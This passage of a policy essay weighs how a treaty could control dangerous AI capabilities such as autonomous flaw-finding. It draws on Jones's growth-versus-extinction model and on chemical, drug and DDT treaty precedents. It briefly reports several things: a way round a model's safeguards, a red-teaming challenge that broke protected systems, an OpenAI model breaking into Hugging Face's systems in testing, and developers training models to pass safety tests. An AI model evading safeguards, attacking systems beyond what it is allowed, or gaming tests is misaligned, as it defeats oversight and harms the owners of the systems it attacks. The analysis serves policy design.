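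The benefit forgone by controlling a capability depends partly on whether it strengthens a weak link, a task that holds back the rest of the economy. In a simple model where software makes up 2% of the economy and other tasks limit output, an unlimited supply of free software would make people only about 2% richer, so losing one software skill would reduce incomes very little. But if hospitals can't adopt AI until someone secures their networks, security is the weak link, and losing a tool that strengthens it would hold back much more than the security industry.

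The time needed to check and repair flaws also limits the benefit of finding them. Anthropic notes that security teams are struggling to check and repair all the bugs that AI models now find. In a second project, Claude Mythos Preview took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of a widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that the result was correct. An estimate that multiplies the number of flaws found by the value of a repair will be too high if nobody has time to make the repairs.

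Economy-wide figures have one use, which is to check extravagant claims. If all of AI adds 4% to output by 2040, a ban on one capability can't plausibly cost 5%. But this check covers only what GDP measures, and GDP largely leaves out the value of a longer life.

### Jones's model of growth against catastrophe

A separate problem arises when the danger is human extinction, because members then have to compare money with everyone's survival. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built a simple model of that choice for AI as a whole. Society decides how many years to run an AI that makes everyone richer but could kill everyone. The model has five main quantities:

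- *g* is how much running the AI for another year raises consumption, meaning what people can buy and use. Jones sets it at 10%, a deliberately generous figure.
- *δ* is the chance of extinction in each year the AI runs. Jones tries 1% and 2%, and says these values are "completely made up".
- *T* is the number of years society runs the AI.
- *c* is consumption per person, which grows while the AI runs.
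- *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. It is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 by the usual official methods and average consumption is around $40,000.

Running the AI for one more year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g.

The left side is the expected loss of life, and the right side is the gain in consumption. If the yearly risk is 1%, the loss is 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should switch the AI on. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, and society should never switch it on. The decision therefore depends on which risk figure is used, and both figures are made up.

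As people become richer, v(c) rises, because life offers more and an extra dollar matters less. With a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the point where v(c) = g/δ. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra income falls, which economists denote by γ. Doubling a person's income halves the value of each further dollar when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. When γ is 2, well-being also has a ceiling, however high income rises.

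When γ is 1, v(c) rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before society should stop. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction.

In a second version of the model, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts the AI. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting. The last column assumes that AI also halves the death rate, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

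| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 1 or lower, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that result unappealing, and notes that a large literature in economics uses values above 1. When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes how much risk is worth taking, because people are already fairly close to the ceiling on utility. Longer lives change it greatly, because years of life gained and lost are in the same units, so the falling value of extra money doesn't shrink the gain.

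Concern for future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. In the case of infinite consumption with γ at 2, when Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

The clearest lesson for a treaty is to list gains in health separately from gains in income. A developer of medical AI could argue that a control would shorten people's lives, and if the evidence is good, that argument deserves much more weight than a forecast of profits. Most uses of flaw-finding save money, so the exception for longer lives would rarely apply to them. Even for medicine, the table assumes a doubling of life expectancy, far more than any single treatment is likely to deliver. A temporary control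 would also delay the gain instead of preventing it.

Members can also apply Jones's condition to a single control by replacing g with the consumption lost to the control and δ with the extinction risk it removes. If v(c) is 6, removing a 0.1% chance of extinction would be worth a permanent loss of up to about 0.6% of consumption.

Governments could agree on both numbers and still disagree about the control. In Jones's model, v(c) is lower for people with low incomes, who gain more from each extra dollar, so they would accept more risk for the same growth. A poor country's government may therefore think it fair to take a risk that a rich country's government considers reckless.

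The model leaves out some reasons for caution. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. It also omits the option of waiting until the technology is safer. A blog post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds that option. In August 2025 its author corrected an error in the code and found that, under some assumptions, society does best by pausing before using the AI.

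### Later work and the treatment of rare disasters

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) turns from whether to run the AI to how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the $10 million that US policymakers commonly use as the value of a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even if future generations count for nothing. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

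Forgone benefit is a loss too, so these figures suggest that a control could forgo substantial benefits and still be worthwhile. This holds only if the control works, and it may not if attackers can download an equally good model.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the economic gains from AI, because nearly all of them have to be automated before growth takes off. They may also bring the dangers forward, because breaking one link can stop the whole chain. His example is someone who misuses an AI with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If he is right, a control during the next few years would forgo relatively little growth and could prevent serious harm. Anyone who expects growth to speed up sooner, as Bayesian Investor does, should estimate a larger forgone benefit.

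An analyst who relies on past losses will miss these dangers. Suppose no cyberattack in the past twenty years has killed thousands of people, but experts put the chance of one that kills 10,000 at 1% a year. The historical record gives an expected loss of zero. The experts' estimate gives an average of 100 deaths a year, a loss of $1 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. A control that forgoes $300 million a year in benefits would look wasteful based on the historical record, but based on the experts' estimate it would pay for itself if it cut the risk by a third.

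Including rare disasters in the estimate doesn't require members to value the distant future above the present. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They argue that democratic governments should not be guided by one common argument based on the interests of future generations, because it would justify reducing the risk of extinction even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices.

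The 1% in the cyberattack example is still a judgment, and a small change in it can affect the result more than any other figure in the estimate. If the chance were 0.2%, the expected loss would be $200 million a year, and the same control would cost more than it could save. Members should therefore see the result for several probabilities, along with the probability below which the control is not worth its cost.

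## Setting the strictness of control, the exemptions and the review

Members can compare the costs of different controls only if the treaty offers more than one. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three levels of control for listed chemicals, and a chemical's legitimate use helps decide which level applies. The convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

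### The three schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The convention bans chemical weapons made from any toxic chemical, listed or not, and whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. DOSH's *Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), a leaflet from Malaysia's workplace safety department, reproduces the permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and some military uses. The lists, called schedules, only identify the chemicals that members must declare and inspectors must check.

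The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the convention. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* contains guidelines for each schedule, under which members consider both a chemical's danger and its legitimate uses. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have been used as weapons or pose a high risk of such use, and that have "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk, often as ingredients of Schedule 1 chemicals, and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have been used as weapons, or could be, and that industry may make in large quantities.

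The duties are in a separate annex on verification. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, covers Schedule 1, and the *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*, on the same site, covers Schedule 2. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII*, on the Federation of American Scientists website, covers Schedule 3.

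| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sarin, a nerve agent | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | Phosgene, used to make plastics |
| Permitted activity | Research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective work, with at most 1 tonne per country | Any permitted purpose | Any permitted purpose |
| Sites to declare | Nearly all producers, except laboratories making under 100 g a year | Those handling more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Those making more than 30 tonnes a year |
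| Inspection | Systematic, with monitoring instruments on site | Above ten times the declaration level, at most twice a year | Random, above 200 tonnes, at most twice a year |
| Export to non-members | Banned | Banned | Allowed with a certificate of who will use it and for what |

A one-tonne limit on sarin has almost no economic cost, whereas the same limit on phosgene would close much of the plastics industry. The guidelines account for that difference by referring to use and production, so nobody has to estimate what plastics are worth. Governments can check tonnages more easily than forecasts of economic value.

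The guidelines are factors for members to weigh, and a chemical doesn't have to fit every one. Saxitoxin, a poison found in some shellfish, is in Schedule 1 even though laboratories use tiny amounts of it for medical diagnosis. Chlorine seems to fit Schedule 3, since it has been used as a weapon and industry makes it in huge quantities, but it is on no schedule. This is probably because so many sites make chlorine that declaring and inspecting them would be unmanageable. Legitimate use can therefore keep a chemical off the lists, although a state that fills shells with chlorine still breaks the treaty.

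An AI treaty could copy this structure by banning the use of any AI system, listed or not, to attack other people's computers. Leaving a capability off the list would then matter less. But members of the chemical convention have given up chemical weapons, while many governments run cyber operations and would probably refuse a similar ban. Without that ban, an AI treaty would depend more on its list than the chemical convention does.

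AI also has no equivalent of tonnage, since one copy of a model can serve any number of users. The closest measure may be the number of legitimate users who need the dangerous skill itself. A developer's total customer count would be a poor substitute because most customers never look for software flaws, and the developer could sign up millions more before a vote.

### Four levels of control for AI

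The mildest level is a duty to *report*. A developer whose model can find and exploit flaws at the listed level would tell its government, which would tell the other members. The report would include test results and describe how the developer guards the weights. Reporting forgoes almost no benefit and lets governments know what attacks to prepare for, but it doesn't stop them. It makes most sense when stricter measures would achieve little, for instance because attackers can already download an equally good model.

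The next level is *safeguards on general release*, which lets anyone use the model but requires the developer to block or divert dangerous requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 this way in June 2026, with a less capable model answering queries on some topics. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all kinds of users, and people who test software for a living probably triggered them far more often. Security researchers often check a server's defences by trying to break in, so restrictions on general models can block their work, as Shao notes in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

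Safeguards also have to improve as models become more capable. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the filters that detect dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei explaining that the filters did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. A treaty could require such delays by setting a minimum performance standard for safeguards and barring a model's general release until its safeguards meet it. This would not work for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

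Under *licensed access*, only approved users get the full capability. Three companies already restrict their strongest cyber tools in this way. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a few approved customers, and Google gives vetted defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber restrictions. Anthropic has two versions of one model. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

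Licensing preserves much of the benefit to defenders. Shao reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also wrote working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Early access gives defenders the head start that OpenAI wants governments to use. But applicants have to wait, and a small hospital may not qualify. An approved user may also be dishonest or have its password stolen. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This could limit the damage if the model mistakes its target, but it is less reassuring if a criminal sets the scope.

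A licence should also cover use by the developer's own staff. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was still in internal testing at the time.

The strictest level is a *ban on development*, which makes sense for a capability that is dangerous even before release and that developers can't contain. A ban could be permanent or last only until safety improves. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants to stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This wording doesn't specify how much improvement is enough or who decides. Johnson reports Amodei's suggestion that legislation could let a US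 federal AI centre determine when a pause is warranted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI altogether infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

Licensing access to the full flaw-finding capability seems best at present, with general release for safeguarded versions that review code and suggest repairs. OpenAI similarly divides access among security professionals between Daybreak Red, which supports simulated attacks, and Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code. A ban would be hard to confine to flaw-finding, because Moonshot's Kimi model became better at exploiting flaws without deliberate training in hacking. A ban would become easier to justify if developers could not prevent theft of the weights, or if their models kept attacking outside systems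 during tests. If open-weight models matched the closed ones, licensing the closed ones would lose most of its purpose. Members would then have to restrict the publication of weights for future models, or accept that reporting was the most they could usefully require.

### When the most valuable capability is also the most dangerous

Graded control can place something very dangerous under the least strict controls because it is also very useful. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, yet it is in the least strict of the three schedules. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity while selling it to customers. A developer might conclude that it can escape strict control by making its product indispensable.

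Supporters of graded control can reply that causing harm remains prohibited even where monitoring is light. A state that uses phosgene as a weapon breaks the same rule as one that uses sarin, even though phosgene is monitored less strictly. The strictest control may also be impossible to apply to something that thousands of legitimate users need, and it would protect nobody if everyone ignored it. GPT-6 Cyber also doesn't receive the mildest treatment, since OpenAI vets the customers.

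This reply is less convincing for AI than for chemicals. A large commercial market for phosgene means more factories to watch, but a thief still has to take and move a bulky, poisonous gas. A single customer of a widely available AI model could do serious damage from a desk, so each additional customer adds to the risk. A large market is therefore a reason for stronger safeguards as well as a reason to avoid a ban.

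Drafters could deal with this by setting a *minimum level of control*. The committee that makes the harm finding would also decide, without considering benefits, the mildest control that the danger allows. Members would weigh benefits only when choosing between that level and stricter ones, or when granting exemptions. If the minimum for flaw-finding were licensed access, the capability's value to defenders could justify more licences or faster approval, but not general release. A developer that wanted a larger market would have to show that better safeguards had reduced the danger.

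States would fight over the minimum, as they would have over the listing. Their experts would at least have to argue about harm, and a mistake would affect one capability at a time. A high minimum makes exemptions more important, because they become the main way to protect a valuable use.

### Designing an exemption

Even under Schedule 1, a country may keep small quantities for the four purposes in the table if it can justify the types and amounts. Most production takes place at one small facility whose individual reaction vessels hold no more than 100 litres. The government declares what the facility did in the past year and what it expects to do in the next. At the other declared facilities, inspectors check that the quantities are consistent with the declared need and that nobody has diverted the chemical.

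Members would need to answer similar questions about an AI exemption. Suppose they restrict autonomous flaw-finding to specialist security firms, and power grid operators ask to use it themselves.

| Choice | Schedule 1 chemicals | Possible exemption for power grids |
|---|---|---|
| Which use? | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | Searching the operator's own systems for flaws |
| Which users? | Mostly facilities that the government approves | Named operators, using a model on the developer's computers |
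| How long? | No fixed end | One year, renewable |
| Who reports? | The government, every year | The operator to its regulator, and the regulator to the treaty's secretariat |
| Who proves continued need? | The government must be able to justify the quantities | The operator, at each renewal |

An exemption has to describe the permitted use narrowly. An exemption for "cybersecurity" would cover almost anything, including an attack on a rival presented as a test of its defences. Limiting it to "the operator's own systems" is better, but grids run on software from outside suppliers, so the exemption should also state whether an operator may test a supplier's product and whom it must tell about a flaw.

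Drafters could choose users with certificates like those that accompany exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members. These name the end user and the intended use, and contain a promise not to pass the chemical on. Such a promise would be weak protection for a model, because models are easy to copy. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can record what each operator does and cut off any operator that goes beyond the exemption. An operator whose systems have no internet connection would need a local copy, with much stricter security.

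Exemptions under the Stockholm Convention usually last five years, which would be too long for flaw-finding because a safer tool that does the same work might be available within a year. But very short exemptions would create too much paperwork for small operators, so their trade association could apply for all of them together. Each report should state how many flaws the operators found and how many they repaired, without describing any that remain unrepaired. Members could then decide on renewal using evidence of the benefit instead of a forecast.

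An exemption should expire unless the user proves a continuing need, because members can't easily show that a power company no longer needs a tool inside its own control rooms. If the user applies for renewal on time but the regulator is late with its decision, the exemption should continue for a few months so that the delay doesn't leave the grid without its defences.

Members can also ease one condition that causes trouble and keep the rest. Countries must normally notify the OPCW 30 days before they transfer a Schedule 1 chemical, but they can give notice as late as the time of transfer when sending up to five milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes. Saxitoxin remains in Schedule 1, and the limits on its use still apply.

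### Reviewing and relaxing a control

Members of the chemical convention left its schedules unchanged for 22 years, until they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1 in 2019, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). This slow pace was less dangerous because the general ban on chemical weapons already covered unlisted chemicals. An AI treaty without such a ban would need more frequent reviews, both to tighten controls and to relax them.

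Setting a review date leaves open what should persuade members to relax a control. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for suitable conditions. The paper assumes a cap on the computing power used in training, similar to the one Scher and colleagues propose, and a treaty signed by NATO's members and China. Finke found no precise model in earlier weapons and environmental treaties, which mainly cover what happens when a state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

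Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. *Accuracy*: does meeting the condition show that the risk has really fallen?
2. *Preservation of sovereignty*: does a state keep a plausible way out if its own assessment changes?
3. *Verifiability*: can members tell without ambiguity that somebody has met the condition?
4. *Precedent*: has a similar condition worked in an earlier treaty?

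The ranking depends on Finke's assumption that governments take AI risk about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. Four of the conditions show how the criteria conflict:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | Medium | High | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
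| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences have improved | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke warns that companies with a stake in frontier AI will put substantial effort into satisfying a condition, whatever its purpose. If a treaty allowed general release of any flaw-finding model that refused 99% of the attack requests in a standard test, developers would train their models to refuse those requests, but slightly different ones might still work. People who want the control to stay can manipulate a condition too. If the condition is a period without incidents, a company that benefits from the control could provoke an incident.

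Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues that shows how much a test's design can matter. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from a protected AI system. They succeeded in many cases, but nobody succeeded in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to anyone, several people beat all ten within five days. A treaty's evaluators should therefore choose new tests after the developer has finished its safeguards, and pay outsiders to break those safeguards. They should also look at results that a developer can't produce by training a model, such as how quickly hospitals and power companies fix the flaws they learn about.

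Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. If no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

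Leaving the conditions until later makes the treaty easier to sign, but it favors a state that wants the limits to end, because that state can refuse every proposal and wait. Developers could spend the fifth year preparing for the limits to expire. Finke mentions one remedy for deadlock, which is to let a designated group of members approve the conditions.

Finke also suggests that limits based directly on capabilities, including autonomous cyberattacks, might not need conditions for relaxing them. A compute cap restricts some harmless models, so members have to raise it as they learn which models are safe, while a precise capability limit would restrict only the dangerous ones. Finke acknowledges that nobody yet has a definition of capability levels that developers can't get around, and that governments may disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict. Even with a perfect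 definition, the right control could change, because flaw-finding becomes less dangerous as people repair old software, and licensing may turn out to burden defenders more than expected.

Members can keep the harm finding in place while they review the control, perhaps every year. Finke envisages raising the compute cap gradually, and members could relax capability controls the same way. They might replace licensed access with general release with safeguards for a trial period, and restore licensing if attacks increased. Publishing the weights should require a separate decision and stronger evidence, because members could not undo publication. If members failed to agree at a review, the control could revert to the minimum level set by the committee, so that a state could not end control altogether by blocking agreement.

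## Protecting developing states' access

A licence or an exemption only helps a state that can administer it. A country with an experienced regulator and several competing suppliers can adapt to a new licensing rule within months, but in a country with neither, the rule can cut off supply even though the treaty permits the use. Partly for this reason, the World Health Organization (WHO) advised governments four times between 2006 and 2015 not to list ketamine, an anaesthetic that some people take recreationally.

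### How the 1971 drug treaty counts benefits

The United Nations' *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* controls drugs that affect the mind. It has four schedules, from Schedule I for very dangerous drugs with little medical value to Schedule IV for less dangerous drugs with high medical value.

Under Article 2, a member state or the WHO can propose listing a drug. The WHO then examines whether the drug can cause dependence and alter how people think, feel or move, or whether people could abuse it much as they abuse drugs already listed. It also examines whether there is enough evidence of actual or likely abuse to warrant international control. It must assess the drug's medical usefulness as well as its harm.

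The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body made up of governments, makes the decision. The WHO's assessment is "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the Commission also takes into account any economic, social, legal and administrative factors it considers relevant.

Experts and governments therefore each consider benefits before a drug is listed. The experts' assessment includes a hospital's need for an anaesthetic, while governments consider a factory's need for a solvent as an economic factor. The Stockholm Convention's scientists, by contrast, decide whether a chemical is harmful without considering its benefits.

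A state can give notice within 180 days that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls on a newly listed drug. Even for a Schedule IV drug, it must still license manufacture, trade and distribution, observe the treaty's rules on import bans, and punish violations. The treaty has no level of control that only requires members to report what they make and sell, so the choice for ketamine was between licensing and no international control.

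### China's proposal to list ketamine

In March 2014, China proposed putting ketamine in Schedule I. The WHO's expert committee reviewed the drug that June and advised against any international control. On 4 March 2015, days before the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs met, China changed its proposal to Schedule IV. According to the Commission's report of the meeting (2015), China wanted to prevent abuse without unduly affecting medical supplies, especially in developing countries. Several governments still had reservations, so China suggested postponing the decision. The Commission agreed by consensus and asked the WHO and others for more information.

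In December, WHO (2015) repeated its advice, concluding that ketamine abuse was not a global public health threat and that control could limit access to the only anaesthetic and painkiller available in large parts of the developing world. Ketamine is easy to inject and needs little equipment, so doctors can use it where they have no anaesthetic gases or specialists. The Global Drug Policy Observatory (2015), a research group that opposed the listing, called it the only anaesthetic for essential surgery in most rural areas of developing countries, where more than two billion people live. China told the Commission that it felt "regret and disappointment" at the WHO's decision, according to notes of the meeting by CND Blog (2015).

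Listing ketamine would not have banned its medical use, but *Ketamine in Europe* (2026), a report by the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA), explains how it could still have reduced access. International control brings licences, import and export authorisations, quotas, reporting duties and higher costs. A clinic that buys a few boxes a year may find no supplier willing to do the paperwork.

The WHO's example was morphine, which is cheap and effective but hard to obtain in most countries because of excessive regulation. This is a real warning, but the comparison is imperfect because morphine falls under a separate and generally stricter treaty, and doctors' fear of addiction probably also limits its use. Phenobarbital, an epilepsy medicine already in Schedule IV, would be a better guide to what China's revised proposal might have done. The case for Schedule I was much weaker, since that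 schedule is meant for drugs with little medical value.

### Could governments overrule the WHO?

The treaty doesn't specify what happens when the WHO advises against listing a drug and governments want to list it anyway. The Commission's secretariat asked the UN's lawyers, who replied that the Commission may list the drug as long as it has taken all the factors in Article 2 into account (UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, *Legal Opinion from the Office of Legal Affairs*, 2015). They stressed that other views were possible.

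The official commentary on the treaty, published in 1976, supports the opposite view. It states that if the WHO finds that a substance lacks the dangerous properties described in the treaty, the Commission "would not be authorized to place it under control". The Global Drug Policy Observatory argued that this made China's proposal invalid. But the passage concerns substances that don't cause dependence or the listed effects on the mind, and the WHO hadn't found that ketamine lacked these properties. It had found that ketamine abuse was not serious enough worldwide to warrant control. Governments have a better claim to share in that judgment about scale than in a judgment about a substance's properties.

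A lawyer writing for the O'Neill Institute, a health law centre at Georgetown University, agreed with the UN that the WHO has no veto but still opposed listing ketamine. The lawyer argued that the economic and social factors were reasons not to list it, because licensing could make an essential medicine harder to get.

The Commission never had to settle the question, because it never listed ketamine. Drafters of an AI treaty should state whether governments are bound by a negative expert finding, a positive one, or neither. Otherwise members will argue about their powers while they are also arguing about the capability.

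On the day it postponed its decision on ketamine, the Commission also decided by consensus to reject WHO advice to list two industrial chemicals, GBL and 1,4-butanediol, which the body converts into the drug GHB. The WHO considered the risk from their abuse especially serious and found no medical use for them. Before the decision, several speakers said that the car, electronics and other industries had no substitute for them.

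So the clause that lets governments consider the needs of a rural hospital also protects a car factory. But the WHO's experts, who had no commercial interest, had examined ketamine's value and compared it with the alternatives, while the claims about industry came from governments in the Commission's debate. Those claims may well have been true, since both chemicals have wide industrial uses. Still, a treaty meant to protect poor countries' access should have independent experts examine such claims, as the WHO did for ketamine.

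### Ketamine in 2026

Ketamine is still not under international control. The EUDA confirmed this in March 2026, and the WHO's description of the substances that governments added to the control lists that month does not include it. UNODC's notice *Five new psychoactive substances and two medicines under review* (2026) lists the seven substances on the agenda for the WHO's October review, and ketamine is not among them.

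The illegal ketamine market has grown a great deal since 2015. UNODC (2026) reported that authorities in East and South-East Asia seized a record 52.5 tons of ketamine in 2025, almost three times the amount in 2024. South Korea's seizures rose from about one kilogram a year between 2015 and 2021 to 140 kilograms in 2025. The EUDA finds that recreational use in Europe is still uncommon in the general population, but more people are seeking treatment, some with lasting bladder damage.

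European traffickers mostly divert ketamine from the legal trade rather than make it, helped by rules that differ between countries. Some EU states treat ketamine as a narcotic and others only as a medicine. In one case, a Dutch group brought in 2,372 kilograms from two pharmaceutical suppliers in Germany within about three months. Prosecutors had to use medicines law, which carries much lighter sentences than drug law.

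Because ketamine isn't on the list, governments also lack data about it. Most countries don't require systematic reporting, so the EUDA can't say how much ketamine factories make, how much Europe legitimately needs or where the surplus goes. Its recommendations include mapping the supply chain and collecting common figures on imports and seizures. An international duty to report could have produced much of this information without requiring rural clinics to obtain a licence, but the 1971 treaty doesn't offer that option.

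The WHO may still have been right. Controls might have driven traffickers to make ketamine themselves, a risk the EUDA also raises, and nobody knows how many surgical operations a listing would have prevented. The harm and the medical need are also partly in different places. According to UNODC, East and South-East Asia accounted for 83% of the ketamine seized worldwide between 2020 and 2024, and Africa for 2%. Seizures partly reflect how hard the police look, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, a government in West Africa could reasonably ask why its surgeons should have more trouble getting ketamine because of a control meant mainly to curb recreational use elsewhere.

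Its surgeons still depend on one drug, ketamine, though. *Should Ketamine Not Be Banned?* (Usman, 2021) reviewed 75 articles on the subject. Many defended ketamine's importance, but none addressed how poor countries could prepare to rely on it less. Usman, an anaesthetist in Nigeria, expected another attempt to control the drug. Keeping an item off a list protects access only until the next vote, and in the meantime nobody has a duty to develop an alternative.

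### DDT: listed but still available

The Stockholm Convention, by contrast, lists DDT in its annex for restricted chemicals. Members must stop making and using it except to control insects that spread disease, especially mosquitoes that carry malaria.

To use this permission, a government notifies the secretariat, which enters the country's name in a public register. A country that stopped using DDT and needs it again can join the register immediately, without a conference vote. Countries using DDT must follow WHO guidelines and may spray only where they have no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. They report every three years on how much they used and why. The conference, with the WHO, reviews at least every three years whether countries still need DDT. The treaty also encourages research into replacements.

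The rules for DDT avoid several of the problems with ketamine. Governments agreed that DDT is dangerous, but countries with malaria kept the right to use it, and treaty members receive figures on its use. The permission has no end date, so health ministries don't have to get a new exemption every five years, as users of other listed chemicals usually do.

The approach suits DDT partly because farmers and malaria teams use DDT so differently. Spraying the inside walls of houses takes far less of the chemical than spraying fields, and an inspector can usually tell which is happening. Ketamine is harder to control this way, because a stolen vial is the same as one in an operating theatre. Flaw-finding AI is more like ketamine, so an AI version of the DDT register would need to control who uses the model and which systems they test, as well as the stated purpose.

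A right to use DDT also doesn't oblige anyone to make it. If the factories close because they lost their other customers, the register does little to protect access. This weakness would be much more serious for AI, because a few companies in a few countries supply the most capable models, and their governments can stop exports.

### The June 2026 export order

The United States did so on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export control order barring every foreign national from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers the same day to ensure it complied.

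The government did not detail its concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were minor, that other public models could find them too, and that defenders do such work every day. This is an argument about marginal risk, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in making it. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

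ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the order the US government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. The order lasted 18 days. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

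The order shows how little protection an ordinary contract gives a foreign user, although it involved no treaty and affected American customers too. A hospital in Ghana that relied on Fable to check its software would have lost the model overnight, with no stated reason and no right of appeal. A treaty that licensed access to flaw-finding models would make such users more dependent on the exporting state unless it also limited that state's power to cut them off.

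### Trusted partners and China's offer

Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies discussed a way around the ban a few days later, at a summit in France. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomats about a possible scheme that would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners". President Emmanuel Macron led the talks and planned to push for European access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

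Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes partners as states or companies that would have to accept conditions of use and oversight that suited Washington. Some such conditions are sensible, because a careless partner could let the model leak. But if one government decides whom to trust, access is likely to follow alliances. Washington might refuse a country that has good security but poor relations with it, and a small, friendly country might wait indefinitely. A treaty could instead publish the security conditions and let any member that meets them qualify.

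China made a competing offer on the last day of the summit. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said Beijing was speeding up plans for a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) contrasts China's cheap or free models with the G7's talk of limited access. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), which is critical of China's plans. Signing doesn't by itself give a country models or chips, but it shows that governments want an alternative to waiting for American approval.

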